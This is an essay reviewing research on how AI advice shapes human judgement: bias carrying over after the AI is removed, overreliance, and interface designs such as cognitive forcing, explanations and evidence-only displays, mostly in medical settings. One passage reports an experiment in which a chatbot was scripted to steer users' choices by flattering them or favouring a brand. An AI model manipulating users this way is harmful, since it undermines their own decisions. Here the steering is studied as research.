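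Participants in the dot experiment seem to have picked up the algorithm's bias by treating its answers as feedback on their own. A wish to stay consistent with their own answers is a less likely explanation, because they had been close to unbiased when working alone, so that wish would have slowed their drift toward the algorithm's bias.

In both tasks, however, the AI kept answering throughout, so these results show bias carrying over from one case to the next while the AI is still in use. Glickman and Sharot came closer to testing removal with Stable Diffusion, a popular AI system that generates images from text. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's, viewed some of the generated images, and then chose again from new sets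 of faces without the images. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%, but hardly changed (28% and 27%) among people who viewed abstract patterns instead. The second round of choices came directly after the images, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

### Bias while the advice is still there

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, measured how far AI recommendations shift a bias that people already have. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe strangers' character from their faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Working alone, they tended to choose stereotypically masculine words for men and feminine ones for women. Recommendations that matched the stereotypes widened this difference,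 and those that contradicted them reversed it.

In the second experiment, people's choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in counter-stereotypical ones. People mostly resisted feminine words for men, and accepted masculine words for women about as readily as feminine ones. When the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the recommendations as short character descriptions, the shares were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

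The recommendations stayed on the screen while people chose, so the participants may simply have copied them. The reversal is still relevant to bias transfer because it shows that an AI can push people's answers away from a bias as well as towards it. But the experiments had no later phase without advice, so they don't show whether the AI changed anyone's own stereotypes or whether either shift in answers would outlast the advice.

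### Practitioners and longer delays

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their participants went from one phase to the next within a single session. They were also lay people applying a rule that they had learned minutes earlier, for a disease that does not exist. A radiologist has years of training to fall back on, and biopsies show her which of her suspicions were wrong. (They would not correct a habit of under-rating masses, because women whose scans she calls benign don't get biopsies.)

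Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, brought the two-phase test closer to practice by repeating it with 86 medical students. The half who had the AI's help in the first phase made more errors on the critical samples than the other half, both during that phase and after the AI was turned off. But these were first- and third-year students, and any medical knowledge they had was no help in the task.

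The study's statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of answers suggests. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that the study's tests treat every answer as independent. In the second phase, the 43 students who had used the AI each classified five critical samples, giving 215 answers. If a few students adopted the AI's rule and made the error every time, the evidence is closer to 43 observations than to 215.

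Practitioners might correct an AI's error by learning from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with practising physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictional patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome right after deciding.

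Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so their rating for the second group was almost exactly right. They may have missed the AI's error because they treated nearly everyone in the first group, and so saw what happened without the drug in only about three of those 30 patients.

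In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they got it or not. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. This shows that feedback from patients may not be enough to correct an AI's error, but it isn't evidence of bias transfer, because the AI's labels stayed on the screen throughout. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians who know nothing else about a disease could reasonably defer to the AI, and that the participants might have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had been told the system was experimental.

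In 2024, Kwong and colleagues reported a case from a real clinic at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. The hospital's account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, describes a nurse practitioner who ran a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted the severity of each case from ultrasound images. The model was in a silent trial, so staff did not use its predictions to decide on care. She nevertheless found that she could anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children she referred for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

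The researchers call this induced belief revision. They distinguish between learning from a model's predictions and learning by collecting and labelling the data that go into it, and the nurse practitioner may have done both. If she did learn from the model, a wish to stay consistent with past answers probably wasn't the reason, because she wasn't using its recommendations to make decisions. But this is one person without a comparison, and three years of reading ultrasounds would probably have changed her judgement anyway. Fewer scans are an improvement only if no blocked kidneys were missed, and the hospital's account gives no figures on that.

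Whole organisations might keep a bias in the same way. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing software in 2020. The psychologist Celeste Kidd suggested in Scientific American that police officials who had used such software for years may have internalised its likely bias. This is plausible, but she did not present it as a finding.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for bias transfer on a large scale by comparing the errors that human forecasters and language models make on different categories of question. If forecasters were absorbing the models' biases, their errors should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT's release. Instead, the correlation between the two error patterns fell from 0.87 before the release to −0.28 afterwards. The earlier resemblance suggests that the models had learned biases that people already had. The later fall is harder to interpret,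 because the mix of questions may have changed. The paper argues that a model that shares people's biases may still do harm by confirming an error that they would otherwise have corrected.

None of these studies tests whether qualified practitioners still make an AI's specific errors days or weeks after they stop using it. The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues measured experienced doctors' unaided work over three months, but it found a lower detection rate overall, not a tendency to miss the growths that the AI missed. A different kind of experiment provides evidence that AI can change people's beliefs for longer. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe it, Corbett and Tangen had an AI talk people out of common misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, those people still held the misconceptions less strongly than people who had a neutral conversation with an AI. The AI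 argued explicitly against a belief, which may have a stronger lasting effect than a series of labels.

### Useful habits transfer too

If people learn from an AI's errors, they should also learn from its correct answers. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* reports a study in which family doctors estimated patients' risk of bowel cancer before seeing the QCancer algorithm's estimate. Their own estimates differed from the algorithm's by an average of 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. The change was small, but these were practitioners judging a real disease, and some wrote that they had learned how much particular symptoms mattered. Agreeing more with an algorithm improves a doctor's judgement only to the extent that the algorithm is right.

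The board game Go provides evidence over a longer period. Vicente and colleagues cite an analysis by Shin and others of games people played before and after AlphaGo, an AI that beat the best human players. People's own moves became more accurate and more original after AlphaGo appeared.

People can also seem to have improved when they have only become readier to give a particular answer. In a study of 289 medical students by Cabitza and Vicente, later reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, students worked with an AI and then alone on cases that depended on a diagnostic sign they had not been told about. Their accuracy when working alone depended on whether they had received feedback on each case while using the AI. Cabitza and Vicente interpret this as learning, but the correct answer to all of those cases was "positive", so students who had only become readier to answer "positive"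 would also have scored higher.

After an AI is removed, its past advice can leave people more accurate on some kinds of case and less accurate on others. In the two-phase test, the medical students who repeated the AI's error were also slightly more accurate than the control group on the kinds of sample that the AI had labelled correctly. Both results could occur if an AI had a low threshold for "positive" and people adopted that threshold. An employer who checked only overall accuracy after withdrawing an AI might therefore see no decline. To find the error, the employer would have to test people separately on the kinds of case that the AI used to get wrong.

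## Controlling when the recommendation appears

Some interfaces deter overreliance by controlling when a practitioner sees the AI's answer, without changing the answer. This lets her examine the case before seeing advice that might mislead her or teach her a wrong rule. These designs are forms of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision.

### Checklists and time-outs in medicine

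Cognitive forcing predates AI assistance and comes from research on diagnostic error. Researchers in that field often attribute wrong diagnoses more to faulty reasoning than to missing knowledge. A checklist makes a doctor go through possibilities she might otherwise skip, and a diagnostic time-out makes her stop and reconsider before committing to a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) distinguish these measures from educational ones, which teach doctors about biases in advance and rely on them to remember the lesson when it matters. The 20-hour course that physicians took before Qazi and colleagues' trial of planted errors was an educational measure.

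Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive forcing improves diagnosis more than education does, but forcing has failed in medicine too. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a checklist, without any AI. The checklist used the mnemonic SLOW to prompt doctors to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. Doctors and medical students worked through ten short online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias, such as overconfidence or base-rate neglect. Half of them had to complete the checklist after each case before continuing.

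People with the checklist got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average, and people without it got 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers wanted about 168 participants and recruited 300, but three quarters gave incomplete or unusable answers, which left about 75. Even so, the confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more, so it is unlikely that the checklist helped by more than about half a case in ten.

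The checklist did not detectably slow people down either. Those given it took 25 minutes in total, compared with 23 for the control group, and the researchers wonder whether some of them clicked through it without thinking. Some of the cases may also have been too hard for a pause to help. Only one of 74 people solved the case on base rates, and a pause does little for someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. In separate interviews, doctors who talked through the cases aloud liked the tool, and some reconsidered how they had first framed the problem. Given the trial's result, however, their approval is poor evidence that the tool works.

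### Three ways to delay the answer

A doctor using a general checklist has to question her own reasoning without being told where it might be wrong. An AI gives her a specific answer to examine, and designers can choose what must happen before that answer appears. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which can be illustrated with the radiologist reading a mammogram.

With the first, she gives her own answer before seeing the AI's, and can then keep it or change it. Researchers use this sequential layout to measure reliance, but here it serves as a safeguard. She has to search the image before she can see an answer to copy, and if the AI disagrees with her, she may want to know why.

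In the second design, she opens the case and sees a message that the AI is processing the image. Its answer appears 30 seconds later. The delay is meant to give her time to form her own view, which she can then compare with the AI's. But she could spend that time on her email and then accept whatever answer appears.

In the third design, the AI's answer appears only if the radiologist presses a button to request it. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, and they may take more interest in the reasons for advice they have asked for. This design is the least restrictive of the three. A radiologist who presses the button as soon as each case opens is using the ordinary display with one extra click, and one who is confident in a wrong answer may never press it.

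That last problem may be serious in work where people don't know what they have overlooked. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) observed 13 practising data analysts as they examined whether football referees' decisions depended on players' skin tone. A hidden experimenter, helped by language models, sent suggestions to their screens, such as controlling for a player's age. The timing of a suggestion affected how helpful the analysts found it. Gu and colleagues also point out that analysts are often unaware of the alternatives to a choice they have made, so they may need help they would never think to request. They were concerned about useful advice arriving too late or not at all, a problem that a design aimed only at reducing overreliance can make worse.

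### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues compared the three designs with ordinary displays in an online experiment, and later work on cognitive forcing for AI mostly builds on their results. They analysed answers from 199 lay people in the United States. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

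A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. The explanation with each suggestion listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, along with how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

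Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The forcing groups got the same advice and explanation through one of the three delayed designs. The researchers pooled the designs within each category for their main comparison.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
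|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI's advice about a meal was wrong, people who saw it with an immediate explanation scored 41 percentage points lower on the choice of ingredient than people who had never seen the AI. Forcing narrowed this gap by 19 points and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. This is a substantial improvement, but the remaining gap of 22 points is still large.

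Accuracy over all the meals did not differ detectably between forcing and immediate explanations. The averages in the table suggest that forcing's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which adds nearly 5 points to the overall score. On the other three quarters, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing, which takes away nearly 4 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues also read the experiment as showing that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice as well as on wrong advice. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of error is.

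The experiment provides little basis for choosing among the three forcing designs. They did not differ detectably, but each participant used only two of nine interfaces (three of which the paper leaves out), so comparisons between single designs are weak. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from answering first.

On average, participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for immediate explanations. They also reported trusting the system slightly less and being slightly less keen to use it with forcing, though these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Distrust may have led them to check the AI's advice more, or they may have come to distrust it after catching its errors.

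### Need for cognition

Forcing requires more thinking, so it might help most those who already enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues checked this by dividing participants at the median score on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. The table shows how each half did when the AI was wrong, with immediate explanations and with forcing.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
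|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Whole decision right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (could be chance) |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (could be chance) |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting AI support to the individual.

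The evidence for a difference is weaker than this suggests. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The researchers tested each half separately and report no direct test of the difference between them.

The groups differed most clearly on the whole decision, which rose by 9 points in one group and 3 in the other. A participant who noticed that the AI had missed the main source of carbohydrates still had to find a replacement for it, because the AI had suggested replacements for a different ingredient. People who dislike effortful thinking may have caught the error but put less effort into finding a replacement, or found that step harder.

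People with a high need for cognition accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions than others did, both with and without forcing. But the others were no better at spotting the errors. They more often chose a different wrong ingredient (38% of the time with immediate explanations, compared with 16%), and the simple overreliance rate does not count such mistakes.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, trusted and liked the forcing interfaces less than the immediate explanations. Ratings from people with a low need for cognition hardly differed between the two, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. They also propose using forcing only when a model predicts that it would improve the decision, which would spare people the effort otherwise.

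### Heart sounds from a failing AI

Buçinca and colleagues expected their results to carry over to experts making critical decisions, who also rely on mental shortcuts. A later test with medical participants was much less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied whether answering first helps people notice that an AI has stopped working properly. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced physicians.

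Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and also saw it as a graph. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first listened to the recording, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again before giving a final answer.

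Answering first made no detectable difference to accuracy over the whole session. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant accepting its recommendation. The simple overreliance rate was therefore 48% for participants who answered first and 35% for the others.

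This does not establish that answering first makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, by more than chance would readily explain. But each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, and a simple test on the published averages for the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09. It is safer to conclude that the study showed no sign of the protection the researchers expected.

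Few participants realised that the AI was failing. In response to an open question afterwards, 12.5% (three people in each group) mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline (33% of those who had answered first and 42% of the others). For the group that answered first, comparing their own answer with the AI's 40 times had not made the decline more obvious.

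### Losing confidence in the wrong judge

The participants who answered first recognised heart sounds about as accurately throughout the session before seeing the AI's recommendation, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall in their final scores. However, their confidence in these first answers dropped from block to block.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers had clearly dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI had not clearly dropped until the fourth. From the first block to the last, average confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell about as much as trust (0.35 and 0.37 points, both on five-point scales). The researchers present their explanation as tentative because they had not planned the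 analysis in advance.

A doctor who believed the advertised accuracy would have had good reason to defer to the AI. If she were right 80% of the time on her own, the AI were right 96% of the time as advertised, and their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in about six out of seven disagreements. If she answered first, she would notice each disagreement, but it would look like further evidence that she was bad at the task. The experiment apparently didn't tell participants whether their answers were right, so the growing number of disagreements was almost the only evidence they had against that impression.

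In the last block, the researchers also paired the sound from one recording with the graph from another, as an additional clue that something was wrong with the system. An attentive participant might have concluded that the equipment was faulty, while a less confident one might have thought she had misheard. The mismatch did not detectably lower the accuracy of first answers, so people could evidently still classify the sounds, but it may have made them more willing to abandon those answers.

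Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the AI always being wrong. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a system that failed suddenly, or one that recovered. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic. The earlier blocks, which had no mismatch, are more informative. In the second and third blocks, people with the AI already did worse than the answer-first group had done unaided.

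### Other failures of forcing

A larger test in psychiatry also found no benefit. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), a study of decision support for depression, noted that nobody had explored how forcing would affect psychiatric decisions. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), Vejandla and colleagues have since tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition. This lends some support to Buçinca and colleagues' concern about that group.

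Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in a setting closer to everyday chatbot use. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that tried at scripted points to steer their choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed 72% of these recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering reduced this to 54%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63%, which did not differ detectably from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but it gives no reason to think that the extra step helped.

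### Showing similar cases and withholding the answer

Cabitza and colleagues in Milan went further than delaying the recommendation and removed it entirely. In their experiment, 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. After a doctor gave a diagnosis, the system showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that supported the doctor's answer and one that went against it. The doctor could then change the diagnosis.

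Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 288 diagnoses, the doctors changed only 16, correcting 11 errors and introducing 5 new ones, a net reduction of about one error per 50 readings. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the similar cases more useful. The specialists had been less accurate at first, so they had more room to improve.

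This is weak evidence that friction helps, and it doesn't show that delaying an AI's answer helps, because the system gave no answer. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look at the X-rays without the system, which might have led to some of the same corrections. The design prevents people from copying a wrong recommendation, but a misleading set of similar cases could still do harm.

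Another of the group's experiments added friction after the recommendation. Again 16 orthopaedic doctors took part, but this time they saw the AI's verdict on each X-ray, followed by two similar cases where it had given the same verdict, once correctly and once wrongly. This was meant to make them question whether to believe the current verdict. Accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The doctors rarely changed their minds, and when they did, it was more often for the worse. Even so, the more experienced doctors valued the reminder more than the less experienced ones did.

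In a third, preliminary study, 11 Swiss radiologists compared an interface that gave a single diagnosis with one that offered three or four possible diagnoses and evidence for each. They thought the second would fit much better into their working conditions and didn't find it noticeably harder to use. This suggests that practitioners may accept some friction if it resembles the way they already reason. The study compared only the radiologists' attitudes, so it isn't evidence that the second interface would improve their diagnoses.

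### What might reconcile the results

The meal and heart-sound experiments contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit for three designs pooled together, while Schlicker and colleagues found none for one of the three, answering before seeing the recommendation. Both results could be right if the other two designs produced most of the pooled benefit, or if answering first helps with some kinds of error and not others.

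The tasks differed in how much a check could reveal. When the AI was wrong about a meal, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from its list. A participant who had looked at the photo for half a minute and noticed the potatoes could spot the omission. The AI for heart sounds only labelled each recording normal or abnormal. A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording, but she would hear the same faint murmur as before, and nothing in the AI's output would show whether she or the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing can get people to put effort into a check, but unlike the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, it can't make the check more revealing.

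People's beliefs about the AI probably matter too. Someone who thinks it often makes mistakes will treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, while someone who has heard that it is 96% accurate may take the disagreement as a correction. This would help explain why the experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also answered first, seldom gave up a right answer. They may simply have trusted themselves more. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians they could easily have missed one.

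De Brito Duarte and Campos also argue, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that remedies such as forcing and explanations can reduce some biases while making others worse. Answering first prevents a radiologist from anchoring on the AI's rating, but she may anchor on her own instead and reject good advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists hardly ever revised an answer once they had given it. Experiments that test only wrong advice will therefore overstate the design's benefits.

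Yes-or-no tasks can exaggerate this problem, because a person who is partly persuaded has no way to show it. Treatment decisions often allow a compromise. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how clinicians used AI advice in cases where both they and the AI often chose poorly. When the advice conflicted with their own view, clinicians seem to have reconsidered and moved their plan part of the way towards the AI's. Such a compromise can be better than either proposal if the right dose lies between them, but if the AI's dose is dangerous, even a partial move towards it does harm.

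The psychiatric result may also reflect the form of the advice, which can matter more than its timing. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the callers' race and religion at random. Biased advice affected participants' decisions when it told them what to do, but not when it took the form of a descriptive flag. If instructions carry more authority than descriptions, delaying an instruction may do little to reduce its influence.

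Differences in method could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people caught errors that had a clear right answer, whereas the psychiatric experiment measured bias, which a participant may be unable to detect in a single case even after long thought. Doctors using O'Sullivan and Schofield's checklist had no AI answer to scrutinise. A lay person spotting the missing potatoes, a psychiatrist resisting a stereotype and a doctor recalling a rare disease all need to stop and think, but each needs different information.

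### A use for the first answer

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether human oversight works. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was working well, it was right 90% of the time, but participants using it scored 81%, so they missed the first standard. They missed the second once the AI began to fail. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect a failing system, because they can follow its output across many patients.

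Answering first could help with that kind of monitoring even where it doesn't improve the doctor's own decision, because it records her unaided judgement in every case. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she would disagree with it in about 26% of cases while it was 90% accurate. She would disagree in 44% of cases if the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, and in 80% if it was always wrong. Software that counted these disagreements could raise an alarm even if the doctor blamed herself for them. It would work less well if the failing AI made the same mistakes as the doctor, as the assistant in Cusacovich and colleagues' study often did, because the two would then agree.

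## Changing what the AI shows: explanations, evidence, questions and warnings

Making a radiologist wait for the AI's rating, or commit to her own first, gives her no new information about whether the AI is right. Other designs add reasons for the AI's recommendation, replace it with evidence, ask questions about it or warn that it may be wrong.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Most research on explanations concerns feature-based ones, which show the parts of a case that most influenced the AI, such as a region of an X-ray or words in a hotel review. Users are supposed to compare these reasons with their own reading of the case and reject the recommendation when the reasons are poor. According to Cau (2025), the evidence is inconclusive on whether such explanations improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite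 a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Explanations can even lead people to accept more wrong advice. Reviewing earlier work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and so never examine the reasons.

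Those who do examine the reasons face another problem, because the AI also gives reasons for its wrong answers. Explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only if they are less convincing to them when the AI is wrong. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, and a heatmap can highlight the correct part of an X-ray next to an incorrect verdict. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its explanations make a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. On average, she will accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. Her accuracy will probably rise, although she has become more prone to overreliance.

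*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers from an AI. Clickable links to sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Users can check an answer against its source, as long as the AI hasn't made the source up. Similarly, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a laborious check easy.

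Confidence scores are meant to direct the user's attention to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI's scores are accurate, and it gives 80 cases a score of 95% and another 20 a score of 60%. It will make about 4 errors in the first group and 8 in the second. A radiologist who closely checks only the 20 doubtful cases could catch up to two thirds of the errors. But the other 4 errors carry a score of 95%, which may make her less likely to question them than if she had seen no score. Scores can also push people towards an answer, as the red triangles marking scores above 60% did in Fogliato and colleagues' study of veterinary radiologists.

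An AI can express doubt in words instead. In another study by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording.

### Partial explanations

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving out part of an explanation would make people think more. A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest, which makes it a form of cognitive forcing. In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different stated lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Each time, the AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

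Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people mainly needed prompting to think, partial explanations should have worked at least as well as full ones. The result fits the cost-benefit account better. People can probably check a path or a grammar correction fairly easily once they see how the AI arrived at it, and a partial explanation leaves more of that work to them.

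De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations in fields such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance is dangerous. But based on their results, a designer who only wanted to reduce overreliance would choose full explanations. Partial ones might be better where a full explanation would be persuasive but hard to check, or where filling in the gaps helps people learn, but these studies did not test either situation.

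People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggested that such people gain most from cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find this pattern in their maze tasks, so it may depend on how much work an explanation leaves to the user.

A contrastive explanation says why the AI gave its answer instead of a plausible alternative. For example, it might tell a radiologist why the system rated a mass benign rather than suspicious, which is closer to what she would ask a colleague. Ghosh and colleagues report that partial and contrastive explanations have both reduced overreliance in earlier work, and that in some cases people also learned more without losing accuracy.

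### Evidence without a recommendation

Explanations of every kind still come with an answer to accept or reject. A proposal called evaluative AI removes the answer. The practitioner decides which possibilities to consider, and the system shows her the evidence for and against each. If she suspects that a mass is benign, the system might list the mass's smooth edge as evidence for this and a cluster of calcium specks as evidence against it. She could then ask for the evidence for and against cancer.

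Evaluative AI is meant to fit how people make difficult decisions. A doctor typically thinks of a few possible diagnoses, looks for evidence that would distinguish between them and settles on the one that best explains her findings. A recommendation with an explanation fits this process badly because it gives her reasons for only one answer, which she may not have been considering. Evaluative AI lets her use her own expertise and gives no verdict, so she can't copy a wrong one. It could also reduce underreliance, because a doctor who distrusts an AI's verdicts may still find its evidence useful.

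One difficulty is that a doctor, like the data analysts in Gu and colleagues' study, won't ask for help with a possibility that hasn't occurred to her, such as a rare disease. The system could propose possibilities, but a list with the most likely at the top is close to a recommendation. The evidence can also be wrong. If the software misreads a ragged edge as smooth, it will list the smooth edge as evidence for "benign", and the radiologist may accept that as readily as she would have accepted a verdict.

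Withholding the AI's verdict is also a disadvantage when the AI is much more accurate than the person. With the fake hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, for example, most people would do better by copying the AI than by weighing the evidence themselves.

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, evidence without a recommendation hardly changed people's evidence threshold, but it slowed them down and did not make them detectably more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues showed doctors similar X-rays without a verdict, and this did not detectably improve their accuracy either. Removing the recommendation therefore seems to prevent some of its influence, but neither experiment shows that it improves decisions.

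Researchers can't calculate an overreliance rate for this design because there is no recommendation to follow. A fair comparison would count people's errors separately for cases where the AI's recommendation would have been wrong and cases where it would have been right.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Questions and challenges keep the recommendation but make it harder to accept without thinking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a paper in the philosophy of technology, makes the most developed argument for them. It distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the AI without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, she follows the AI despite knowing about that evidence.

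Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with an experienced radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees the nodule's spiky edges and the patient's significant smoking history, knows both are warning signs, and still discharges the patient. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which they attribute to excessive trust in the system.

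It can be hard to tell which form an experiment has found. In a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut that engine down, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. But we can't tell from the error rates alone how many pilots read the instruments and followed the checklist anyway.

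A reflection machine asks the user questions about a recommendation before she acts on it. In the medical version Haselager and colleagues proposed, it might ask why the system made this recommendation, point out that the patient is unusual, or ask her to consider a less likely disease. She has to respond, which is meant to make her take responsibility for the decision.

Users could come to rely on the reflection machine just as uncritically. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because the machine asks questions instead of giving answers. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a question about pneumonia still directs a doctor's attention to pneumonia and away from other possibilities. If the machine usually asks about anything odd, she may also assume that nothing is wrong when it asks nothing, which would be an error of omission.

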